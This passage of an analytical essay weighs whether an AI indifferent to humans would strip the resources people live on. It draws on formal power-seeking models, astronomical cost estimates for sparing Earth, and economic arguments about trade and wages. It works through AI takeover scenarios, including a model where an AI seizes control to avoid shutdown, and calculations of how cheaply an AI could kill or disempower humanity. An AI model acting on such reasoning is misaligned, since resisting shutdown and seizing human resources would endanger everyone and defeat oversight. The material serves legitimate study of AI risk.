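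If it burns *h* instead, it has four units of energy and doesn't have to damage *b*. On the first step it burns a bit in *h*. On each of the next three steps it burns another bit in *h* and flips a bit in *b*, and on the fifth it flips the last bit in *b*. Region *h* ends as XXXX, region *b* ends as 1111, and the score is 4.

Here *u* is 2, *U*(*b*) is 4, and burning a bit is a free lunch, so Theorem 2 applies. The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something from *h*, but in this example it takes everything. Its best score is still 2 with one bit from *h*, 3 with two or three bits, and 4 only with all four. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a more general version for an agent that cares about every region except *h*. If the other regions contain at least as many 0s as *h* has bits, every optimal plan burns all the bits in *h*, or all but one.

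Now suppose the agent does value *h* as it is, so that an untouched *h* is worth *v* to it and an altered *h* is worth nothing. Leaving *h* alone then scores 2 + *v*, while burning it still scores 4. The agent prefers to spare *h* only if *v* is greater than 2, and has no preference if *v* is exactly 2. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold. Burning only part of *h* would be pointless, since the agent would lose all of *v* and gain less energy than by burning the whole of *h*.

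### Caring about the wrong thing

The value *v* is a variation on the Bit Universe. In the original, an agent that cares about *h* values the number of 1s in *h*. Suppose each 1 in *h* is worth *w*, with *b* as before. The best plan then depends on *w* as follows.

| Worth of each 1 in *h* | How *h* ends | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/2 | XXXX | 4 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | X11X | 3 + 2*w* |
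| More than 1 | 1111 | 1 + 4*w* |

The pattern 0110 doesn't survive in any row. If it stands for the arrangement people need to live, they lose it even when the agent cares more about their region than about its own project. More generally, Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent in the Bit Universe does not leave *h* alone, whatever its values are.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the weights come from outside the model. Human designers would presumably choose them, and he thinks they could easily make the weight of *h* large. The agent would then move resources into the human region, which he does not find obviously bad. As the table shows, a large weight might not be enough, because the designers would also have to give weight to the right thing. But he is right that the theorems don't show that designers would get this wrong. Benson-Tilsen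 and Soares simply assert, citing other work, that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

### Whether plenty elsewhere would protect people

The same toy universe can model Tipler's argument if we add a third region, *c*, with four bits and weight 0. The agent can now burn *c*, turn all of *b* into 1s and reach its highest possible score without using *h*. Theorem 2 no longer applies, because resources from *h* would not raise the score. Theorem 1 still applies, so burning *h* as well would be equally good, and even a tiny advantage or cost would decide whether the agent does it.

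If *b* had eight bits to flip instead of four, *c* would not be enough to flip them all. The agent would score 6 by burning *c* and some of *b*, and 8 by burning both *c* and *h*, so it would burn both *c* and *h*. Plentiful resources elsewhere therefore protect people only if they satisfy the agent's goal completely, or if the remaining improvement isn't worth the effort of taking what people have.

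In reply to Tipler, Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an AI might find much more energy in space than on Earth, but say this does not show that it would leave the Earth alone. That conclusion would follow only if stripping the biosphere took more resources than it yielded, which they find implausible because the biosphere is so rich in energy.

### What the theorems take for granted

The theorems assume indifference and a net gain, and derive interference from them. The definitions of indifference and a cheap lunch make both assumptions explicit. Benson-Tilsen and Soares openly call their theorems "not mathematically difficult" and expect them to seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares then directed, also includes the net-gain condition. It says that highly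 capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided that the resources are worth more than what it takes to extract them.

Thorstad finds the results plausible but not new. He compares them to his own treatment of coffee beans, whose welfare matters little to him and which he grinds to powder every morning. His main objection is that a general argument about power-seeking has to cover many kinds of agents, including those that care about humanity. For them, Theorem 3 only describes a trade-off. Most people sometimes move resources, and often they should. Someone who predicts a catastrophe would have to show that an AI is likely to face a trade that takes enough from humans to disempower them permanently, and that it would think the trade worthwhile.

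This is a serious objection to using the model as support for Bostrom's thesis. It weakens the argument about resources less, because that argument is already about indifferent agents. For them, the theorems rule out one reply, that an agent with no interest in a place would have no reason to go there.

However, even an indifferent agent's interference need not cause extinction. A non-null action is any action that brings back something new. If the cathedral machine buys lead from the villagers with money it has no other use for, that is a non-null action, and it could satisfy Theorem 2 this way for centuries. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an agent to trade only while trade brings in more than force would, but whether it does depends on facts about people and machines that the theorems do not specify.

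*Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, an online summary of the paper, at first said that Benson-Tilsen and Soares had proved instrumental convergence. A reader objected that a claim about real agents is not a mathematical fact, so nobody can prove it. The reader said that people can instead build toy models in which instrumental convergence happens, then ask how much the result changes when the model changes and how relevant the model is to reality. The reader expected the result to hold in a wide range of toy models. Thorstad notes that most later theorems build on Turner's model, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has had fewer such variations.

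### Simplifications that make little difference

The proof of Theorem 2 needs only that the state of region *i* makes no difference to the total score. The other regions' scores could combine in any way, so the proof doesn't depend on adding them up. Adding up separate scores looks like a strong assumption, since most people's values don't work that way. For example, a cathedral might be worth more with a town around it.

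The assumption that regions are independent is also unrealistic, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, because physics has no such boundaries. Dropping it would not generally help the people in *h*. An agent could ruin a place without ever acting there, just as smoke and waste heat from a factory drift into the next valley. Such effects would protect people only if harm to their region spread to something the agent valued. Tarsney worries more broadly that a result based on fixed regions and particular rules for producing resources gives only limited support to a claim about agents in general. His own theorems, which use no regions, also favour gaining all-purpose resources.

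The agent in the model also plans perfectly and knows everything relevant, which no real system does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their model is therefore not suited to predicting when a limited system would start to behave this way. They argue that if a perfect planner would strip a region of its resources, a powerful but imperfect one very probably would too, if it could figure out how.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, the follow-up to Turner's theorem, gives some support to the idea that perfection isn't essential. It replaces optimality with a looser condition, that changing the settings of a decision process can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. A process that always picks the same action fails this condition. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so does a learning algorithm called DQN, which never leaves the first room whatever the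 rewards are. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be easier to redirect, and so to tend more strongly to keep their options open. Their theorem is about numbers of outcomes, so it doesn't show that an imperfect agent would take resources from a region it is indifferent to. It does suggest that imperfection alone is a poor safeguard, especially under premise 5, that the AI is able to take what people live on.

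### Simplifications that weaken the conclusion

It matters much more that the agent's score depends only on how the world ends up, so the agent cannot care about what it does along the way. A real AI might be indifferent to the village and still refuse to enter land without permission, because it has a rule about its own conduct. The model cannot represent such a rule, because the rule is not a preference about the final state of any region. An agent that followed the rule could leave the village alone even if, by Theorem 2, every optimal plan used the village.

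Tarsney leaves a similar possibility open. He points out that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so an aversion to power need not change whether agents tend on balance to seek power or avoid it. That is a fair point about agents with random goals, but developers could deliberately try to train such rules into an AI.

Thorstad suggests several ways to build an agent that resists bad trades. One is to have it estimate the probability γ that humans would judge an action not to be a moral catastrophe, and multiply the action's value by γ. In the first version of the Bit Universe example, burning *h* would then be worth 4γ. If humans were sure to accept the alternative, the agent would leave *h* alone whenever γ was below 1/2. Multiplying by γ² instead would raise that threshold to about 0.71. But such an agent takes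 account of what humans think, so premise 1 no longer describes it. The proposal is a way to avoid building the indifferent agent, and its success would depend on whether developers could get a powerful AI to follow the rule and estimate γ honestly.

He also suggests bounded utility, or a limit on how good any outcome can be. The agent in the model already has such a limit, because there are finitely many states. In the worked example the limit is 4, and the agent burns all of *h* to reach it. A limit helps people only if the agent can get close to it without using their resources.

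The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, so it has no body that can break down and needs nobody to keep it running. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this unsatisfactory and say they can represent the agent's death only crudely, for example as a state after which its actions have no effect. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about ‘formalizing instrumental goals’*, argues that this omission could reverse the conclusion. An AI that might break down, and that doesn't fully understand what it depends on, could be very gentle with people to avoid killing itself by accident. Neyer, who had worked on data centre reliability at Google, reports that getting a robot to re-seat optical cables dependably is very hard.

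Richard Ngo replied that this was a good argument against suddenly killing people but not against gradually automating them away. Donald Hobson added that an AI would soon stop relying on chips made by humans. Their replies seem right about the long run, since people would lose this protection once machines could maintain each other. Until then, the omission is a weakness in the model. It can also work against people because, as Neyer notes, an AI that understood its surroundings poorly might use up something it needed.

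Finally, nobody in the model resists. Other agents can be present only as part of a region, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent can predict how they will respond. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) disputes that such prediction is possible, because others adapt to what an AI does, and what it learnt in training then stops being true. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI with many capable rivals would simply take what it wanted, but it applies less to an AI that has already defeated them.

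*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) adds people who can switch the agent off. The agent earns one unit of reward per step. In the paper's example, it discounts future reward by 1 per cent per step, and humans have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down at each step. Cooperating is then worth about 50 units. Seizing control, which Saklakov assumes always succeeds, is worth 99 units minus a one-time penalty for the fight, so it is the better choice for the agent if the penalty is less than about 49 units.

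If people never switched the agent off, cooperating would be worth 100 units, and the agent would have no reason to fight even if it lost nothing by fighting. Saklakov's agent has nothing to gain from humans except its own safety, whereas the agent in the resource model is in no danger and takes what humans have because it is useful. A promise never to shut an AI down would therefore remove the first agent's motive but not the second's. Saklakov does not work out what would happen with several AIs, which might join forces against humans or compete with one another. Competition would make the village harder to seize, but it wouldn't give any of them a reason to leave it to the villagers.

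## What sparing humans would cost in energy and time

Premise 3 says that taking the resources humans use would yield a net gain, but whether it would depends on the quantities involved. Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, expects AIs to leave humanity alone because humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, whereas AIs can expand into the entire universe. He thinks they will "leave the Earth, and never look back", much as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley, where our species began. The comparison counts against his prediction, because people spread across the world without giving up the valley. Millions of them farm there today, and Kenya generates electricity from its underground heat.

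Only the net gain matters to an indifferent AI, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied to Tipler. Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that the AI can harvest both the Sun and the Earth rather than choose between them. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2024 with the example of Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion and still would not give you $77 just because you asked.

If other resources are abundant, an AI might still take longer to get to the ones humans live on. A commenter on Soares's post argued that an AI would have a limited number of machines at first and would send them where they were most useful, which might not be the Earth's forests. Another replied that it would simply build more machines. Both could be right, since an AI might start with the richest resources and move on to poorer ones later if they were still worth taking.

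### What the living world would yield

Soares gives the biosphere as an example of a resource worth taking, since an AI could burn it for energy. He recalled that burning a square metre of it gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, but warned that he had not done the calculation for years.

His figure holds up. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and about half of that reaches the ground. Averaged over the whole surface, this comes to about 1.5 × 10⁷ joules per square metre per day. Land plants contain roughly a trillion tonnes of dry matter, or 6 to 7 kilograms per square metre of land. Dry wood releases about 18 million joules per kilogram when burned, so the plants on a square metre of land hold about 1.2 × 10⁸ joules, equal to about eight days of sunlight.

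Burning plants would therefore yield a net gain, but the AI could do it only once. If a power station turned a third of the energy from burning them into electricity, solar panels on the same ground would generate as much in about two weeks, even if they captured only a fifth of the sunlight. One commenter noted that an AI could burn the plants first and then install the panels.

The energy an AI could get from burning the Earth's plants would matter less the further it had already expanded. All the plants on land hold about 2 × 10²² joules. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts (Ord 2021, *The Edges of Our Universe*), so the plants could supply it for about 50 years. The Sun gives off the same amount of energy in about 50 millionths of a second. Soares argues that the extra energy could speed up an AI's early work. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on Soares's post,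 agrees but considers the effect negligible compared with what the AI would give up to keep the Earth livable.

People's own needs are small by comparison. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, so 8 billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This is a bare minimum because it assumes that food is produced without waste and people are kept warm in sealed buildings. People who live on the surface and eat crops depend on sunlight for the whole planet, which is about 200,000 times as much power.

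### How a Dyson swarm would darken the Earth

A Dyson swarm is a very large group of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and catch much or all of its light. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could build one by taking Mercury apart. Thin mirrors would concentrate sunlight onto engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to cover a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit with a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, which is thicker than the mirrors need to be.

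In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, dismantling Mercury begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. They assume that the system turns a third of the sunlight it catches into usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into throwing rock off the planet, and that turning the rock into working collectors takes five years. Each new collector beams power back to the mines, so the digging keeps speeding up. On these assumptions, dismantling the planet takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

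The same assumptions imply a very large net energy gain. Making and installing a square metre of collector takes about 7 × 10⁸ joules. The collector then delivers about 3,000 watts, so it produces that much energy in less than three days. Armstrong and Sandberg's design needs less than 0.1 per cent of the planets' mass, though one commenter on Soares's post doubted that the solar system has enough usable material. Nobody has ever built a self-expanding mine, but Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details matter little as long as each round of collectors powers a larger one.

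The Earth is further from the Sun than Mercury, so a complete swarm would be between us and the Sun. People would notice very little for more than 25 years, then lose their daylight within a few years. The daylight would go much sooner if machines could finish a collector in months instead of five years.

Soares says the biosphere would then freeze. That depends on where the swarm sends its waste heat, because nearly all the energy it uses ends up as heat. If the heat left evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, but as infrared radiation, which plants cannot use. The planet would be warm but dark, and crops would still fail.

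### What a gap for the Earth would cost

An AI that wanted to spare people could leave a gap in the swarm. The least it would have to give up is the light that now falls on the Earth. The Earth's radius *r* is 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and its distance from the Sun *d* is 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. Its share of the Sun's light is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius *d*:

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

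This is a little under one part in two billion. Yudkowsky chose the sum of $77 because it is the same share of $170 billion.

The actual loss depends on the swarm's design. If each collector moved aside whenever it was about to block the Earth's light, the swarm would lose only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its output. Collectors that cannot steer would have to leave a whole band empty, because the Earth orbits the Sun. A band just wide enough for the Earth's disc, as seen from the centre of the Sun, would take up about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere.

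Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is 109 times as wide as the Earth. For the whole Sun to shine on the Earth, a gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across. That is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere's area, and a permanent band of the same width would take up 0.7 per cent. But most of the light passing through the gap would miss the Earth, and extra collectors further out could catch it, so the minimum loss is still 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output.

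A permanent band would also be hard to keep clear, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. Only collectors light enough to hover on the pressure of sunlight could stay out of the band, and Armstrong and Sandberg's are far too heavy. It is therefore more practical for the collectors to move aside, although the AI would have to keep steering them for as long as it wanted people to have daylight.

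A gap in the swarm would also not be enough. If the swarm gave off its heat evenly, the Earth would receive a similar amount of infrared on top of its usual sunlight, which would warm it by 50 degrees or more. To keep people alive, the AI would have to direct the heat elsewhere or shield the Earth from it. Neither would need much material compared with the swarm, but an AI indifferent to humans would have no reason to do either.

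### Heat from industry on Earth

Industry on the ground might make the Earth unlivable before a swarm did. Almost all the energy machines use turns into heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get hotter to radiate more. The 12 trillion watts that humanity uses warm the planet very little, adding about 0.02 watts per square metre. At about 150 times that level, waste heat would warm the planet roughly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. At about 14,000 times, it would equal all the sunlight the Earth intercepts, and the surface would become far too hot for people.

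An industry that doubled every year would pass the first of these levels in a little over seven years and the second in about fourteen. In Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, the swarm would still be too small at that point for anyone on Earth to notice.

This applies to energy from nuclear reactors or beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the Earth anyway. But they can't supply more energy than the sunlight that reaches the ground, and they take up land.

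Christiano considers the by-products of rapid industrialisation a more plausible and much more important threat than the swarm. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research also expects industrial growth to kill everyone if the AIs in charge have no motive to prevent it. For example, he thinks they could boil the oceans.

An AI could avoid this by putting its industry in space. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs only a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury to get started, so most of the growth could happen far from people. The main drawback of sparing people may therefore be delay, because the AI would lose any head start it could have gained by building as fast as possible on Earth, where the factories and mines already are.

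### What a delay would cost

Time matters to an AI with large ambitions because reachable resources, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever get to, keep shrinking. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so every year some distant galaxies pass the point where even a spacecraft travelling at almost the speed of light could never catch them.

Ord calculates that the region we can still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so the fraction of the region lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. The fraction is nearly the same for any travel speed from 2 per cent of the speed of light up to the speed of light.

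Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. He puts the total gain from killing humans at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of the AI's resources. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that sparing humans would take well under a billionth of the AI's resources. He adds that the AI could save more by destroying the biosphere and keeping people in shelters. Uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, would save still more and might take only about a trillionth. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would not have agreed to it.

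Ord's rate lets us convert between delays and shares.

| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost | How it compares with the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 in a trillion | Greenblatt's figure for keeping people only as uploads |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | Near the middle of Christiano's range |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | The longest delay Greenblatt thinks likely |
| 5 years | 1 in a billion | The upper end of Christiano's range |

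The estimates are therefore consistent with the astronomy. The length of the delay is much less certain, and both men present their figures as guesses. We can roughly check it using Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. If the swarm grows from one square kilometre of collectors to full size in 31 years, it doubles about 55 times, or about once every seven months. An AI that began with a tenth less equipment in order to protect the Earth would finish about a month late, and one that began with only a hundredth as much would finish nearly four years late.

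The delay may therefore be longer than a month if the AI would have to give up most of its early industry on Earth. But even with a four-year delay, the share lost would be slightly less than one billionth, so the conclusion that the share is tiny is more secure than the guess of one month.

Delaying the swarm would not necessarily delay the AI's space probes by as much. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a complete swarm could launch probes to every reachable galaxy with at most six hours of its energy output, if the self-copying part of each probe weighs only 30 grams. A swarm one-hundredth the size would need 25 days. An AI that cared only about distant galaxies could therefore launch its probes years before the Earth went dark, though it would still have uses for the Sun afterwards.

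### Which cost is largest

An AI that wants as much of the universe as it can get would lose far more from the delay than from anything else about sparing us. Ord estimates that between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars are within reach. The sunlight that reaches Earth is less than a billionth of the output of one of them, the Sun. Such an AI would therefore lose almost nothing by leaving us that sunlight for as long as the Sun shines, compared with what it would lose from a month's delay.

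The losses rank differently for an AI whose goals stop at the edge of the solar system. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so by missing one month of its light, the AI would lose about one part in 60 billion of the total. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would lose it nearly 30 times as much. If the AI also wanted matter, as a paperclip maximiser would, sparing the Earth itself would be a bigger sacrifice, since it makes up about 0.2 per cent of the mass of the planets, which is a noticeable share.

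All the figures for delay assume that the AI is patient, meaning that it cares about a galaxy it will reach in ten billion years as much as about one it could have today. If it instead valued everything 1 per cent less for each year of waiting, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 1,200 of that value, 50 million times the loss to a patient AI. Greenblatt names impatience as one of the main exceptions to his argument. He adds that impatient AIs are less likely to attempt a takeover, because much of what they want would lose its value before they could get it, and more likely to accept a deal with humans. An AI racing against a rival might also consider a month's delay a serious loss, however patient it was.

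Ord's figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, though he notes that some evidence casts doubt on it. If the expansion stopped accelerating, galaxies might stay within reach much longer, and a patient AI would lose even less by waiting.

### A tiny share of a vast total

A month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 60 billion of the resources it could reach, which is about a quarter of a galaxy. Even at the low end of Ord's range, that is more than 10 billion stars, more than one for every person alive. A paperclip maximiser that waited a month for our sake would give up far more paperclips than it could make from the solar system.

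Whether to look at the share or the total depends on what the loss is compared with. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that humanity should look at the share when it decides how quickly to expand into space. He explains in his later paper that a year's delay would be worth it if it made success more likely by one part in 5 billion. Likewise, an AI that cared nothing for people would still gain by waiting a month if keeping them alive improved its prospects by more than one part in 60 billion.

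Because sparing humans would take only a small share of the resources available to an AI, Christiano concludes that even a very weak preference about humans, for or against, would matter more to it than those resources. Soares argues that an AI with no such preference and no practical use for people would take what they live on to save a month, or even a second.

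## Whether humans would be worth keeping as workers or trading partners

An indifferent AI might still spare people if their work was useful to it. Premise 4 is that no practical reason to leave humans in possession of the resources they live on (*K* in the earlier notation) outweighs the net gain from taking those resources. The most obvious practical reason is that people grow food, mine copper and repair power lines. A well-known result in economics suggests that an AI might gain by leaving some of this work to people even if it did all of it better.

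### Comparative advantage

The principle of comparative advantage is that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrated it in 2024 with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Time for 10 hot dogs | Time for 15 buns | 30 of each, alone | 30 of each, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
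| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both buns and hot dogs faster than Sylvania, but it gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Sylvania therefore makes only hot dogs, 45 of them, while Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs. They then swap 30 of Freedonia's buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs.

Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog leaves both countries better off. Comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains, as the economics website Econlib points out. At two buns per hot dog, Sylvania saves five hours and Freedonia saves one. But if Freedonia could dictate terms, it would push the price down towards 1.5 and keep nearly all of the gains.

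### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone, and it assumes that both countries survive and neither can take the other's land. Yudkowsky complains that people apply it to superintelligence without checking these assumptions. European settlers bought furs from Native Americans for generations and also took most of their land, because the trade was not necessarily worth more to them than the land.

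Trading with a person can benefit an AI more than ignoring them but less than taking the resources they live on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the land and energy that keep one person alive would be worth 100 units to an AI if it used them itself. The person's best work is worth 3 units to the AI after wages, and taking the resources would use up 10 units. The AI gains nothing by ignoring the person and 3 units by trading, so trade is better than isolation, as the theorem predicts. But it gains 90 units by taking the resources, after subtracting the 10 used to take them.

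With the other numbers unchanged, the AI would do better to trade if any one of these were true:

- the person's work was worth more than 90 units;
- taking the resources cost more than 97;
- the resources were worth less than 13.

The loss from taking deters the AI less over a longer period. If the 100 and the 3 are yearly amounts but the AI loses the 10 only once, then over ten years taking brings a net 990 and trading brings 30. The one-time loss would have to exceed 970 to protect the person for that long.

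The 3 could also be negative. One reader of Yudkowsky's argument compared hiring humans to letting a toddler cook dinner with $77 of ingredients. The toddler may well have a comparative advantage in something, but supervision, delay and spoiled food can make the help worth less than nothing.

### Ants, horses and better partners

In 2007 J. Storrs Hall suggested that powerful AIs would behave ethically in order to gain from trade. Mark Waser went further the next year, arguing that cooperation and trade, like resources, are useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that we can reasonably expect trade to serve an AI better than force only if the AI is not much more powerful than all of humanity.

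In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, argues that we would trade with ants if we could talk to them, in response to people who often cite ants to doubt that AIs would trade with us. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar, and she guesses that they would work for $5. A colony that strips a small carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, more than her estimate of the crumbs dropped on a small cafeteria's floor. Ants could also clean the insides of pipes or look for leaks in walls. We can't get this work by force, because killing ants gets us only their dirt and a few crumbs. Grace thinks the main obstacle to trade with ants won't apply between AIs and humans, because AIs will be able to talk to us.

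Grace's argument shows that weak creatures can be useful to strong ones, but it leaves out the land the weak creatures live on. Five dollars is a good price for having ants clean a floor, but it would not persuade a motorway company to reroute a road around their colony. Grace also notes that even an unskilled creature can offer to move out of the way, which saves someone the effort of killing it. That makes the land easier to take, and it helps the creature only if it has somewhere else to live. She concedes that people will at some point be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us, though she expects us to remain useful in some niches for a while.

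Horses are a closer comparison, because people did put them to work. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules during the First World War and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could pull ploughs as well as ever, but tractors and lorries did the work more cheaply, and farmers switched the fields that had grown oats and hay to other crops. Yudkowsky observes that it is not always profitable to feed horses enough hay to live on. Soares adds that the horses that remained after they stopped being useful are there because some people enjoy having them, which in the notation is *F* rather than *K*.

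Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, own land and go to court. But retraining helps only if some trade still pays enough to live on, and owning land protects people only while someone enforces their ownership.

Soares also says that one big reason we haven't taken cows apart for their materials is that we don't yet know how to reassemble the parts into something more useful than a cow. A sufficiently capable AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner. This makes the test much harder to pass, because *V* then includes the best workers the AI could build and run with the same resources, and people would have to be more useful than anything that could replace them.

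How human workers would compare with AI chips depends on how the workers are fed. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that area would supply about 65 kilowatts on average, enough to run dozens of today's AI chips, so a worker fed by farming would have to be worth more than those chips. The human body itself runs on 100 watts, which would not power even one such chip. Workers fed by an efficient factory would therefore take far fewer resources to keep, but they would have lost the fields and the open air.

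### When a wage would cover a person's keep

Economists have studied the related question of what human work would earn if machines could do all of it but the law still protected property. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that as computing power grows, wages approach the opportunity cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work. If a computer could do an hour of someone's work with computing time that would earn $2 elsewhere, an employer would have no reason to pay that person much more than $2 an hour.

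In his model, machines take over all bottleneck work, meaning the tasks that growth depends on, but may leave some other work to humans because computers are more useful elsewhere. According to Fortune's (2026) report on the paper, most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to bother replacing. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading the paper as a formal version of the argument about trading with ants.

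Labour's share of total income falls to zero in this model. That need not make anyone poorer, since a shrinking share of a fast-growing total can still be a larger amount. What matters for survival is whether the wage buys enough to live on. If reproducing a person's work for a year takes *c* units of computing, each worth *p* elsewhere, and a year's keep costs *m*, then the work covers the keep when

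*c* × *p* ≥ *m*.

A person who works 2,000 hours a year at $2 an hour earns $4,000. Some people live on less than that today, but they might not be able to if food and land became more expensive.

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models what happens to rents when AI makes some goods very cheap while land and energy connections stay scarce. In a symmetric version of the model, the result depends on ρ, the percentage by which the value of one more unit of the cheap goods falls when someone has 1 per cent more of them. If ρ is above 1, people spend less on these goods as they get cheaper and use the savings to bid up rents, so a worker's daily pay could buy more and more software but less and less land. If ρ is below 1, rents fall, and if it is exactly 1, they stay the same.

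AIs that wanted land for themselves would bid rents up towards what the land is worth to them, and a person whose work is worth 3 units could not rent land worth 100 units to an AI. People who had nothing to live on except their labour would then be in much the same position as if AIs had taken the land by force. But landowners could live on rent, and a government could tax the AI economy to support everyone else.

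*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Barnett's rough estimates of a 33 per cent chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 67 per cent chance that they do so within a century. The reasoning is that AI would greatly increase the supply of labour, and each additional worker would add less to output.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which simulates firms that combine human and AI workers, gives more reason for hope. People can stay cost-effective alongside a superintelligence if their wages reflect both how productive they are relative to it and what computing costs, and are still at least what they could get without the job. That last condition doesn't rule out wages too low to live on, because someone with no land or savings may get nothing without the job and might accept such a wage.

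All these models assume that AIs respect property. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a human and an AI economy on one finite planet may conflict over energy, land and minerals. A sufficiently capable AI might then disregard human property rights and set people's incomes as it liked, possibly at zero. The paper's policy proposals apply only if this does not happen. After a takeover, even a good wage would not protect a worker, because the AI would not have to pay rent and could weigh the worker's value against other uses of the land the worker lives on.

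### An AI that taxes people

In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson argues that an AI strong enough to take everything might still choose to take only part. His AI wants zinc, which people mine. If it steals all the zinc this year, it gets a large amount *S*, but people then have little reason to mine more and it gets only *s* in each later year. If it takes a moderate tax *T*, people keep working and it collects *T* every year. With a discount factor δ, the value today of one unit received next year, taxing is at least as good when

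δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, if *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI prefers to tax whenever δ is above two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It would rule as a "rational autocrat", disempowering humans but not driving them extinct. If it enslaved people, it would have reason to feed and educate them and give them medical care.

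Thompson also suggests that if there were rival AIs, people could move to the one that took least. If an AI had only one chance to take from people, and so no long-term stake in them, they could mine just enough zinc for themselves until it paid in advance for more, since it can't steal zinc they haven't mined. He adapted this idea from research on how communities in west central Africa dealt with bandits before colonial rule.

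The weak point is *s*, which covers what an AI can collect from people it has robbed but leaves out what it could produce without them. Suppose machines on the same land would yield *M* a year, after their own costs. The AI would compare *T* every year with *S* now and *M* every year afterwards. If *M* is 50 in the example above, taking everything is better for the AI this year and in every later year, however patient it is. People could not protect themselves by refusing to mine either, because the AI could take the mine.

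Thompson suggests that people's output might stay valuable because the AI's computing power would have better uses than mining. He discusses a self-sufficient AI only in his conclusion, where he thinks it would have little reason to steal and that people might bribe it to limit the incidental harm it did. But an AI that has no use for human products can still have a use for land, and people would have to bribe it with something it couldn't take.

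### Contracts and property for AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes using the law to make trade more attractive than conflict. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can.

They begin with a game between humans and AIs. If both attack, each side ends up with 1,000 units. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with less than if neither had. A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack the losers would have no court to turn to.

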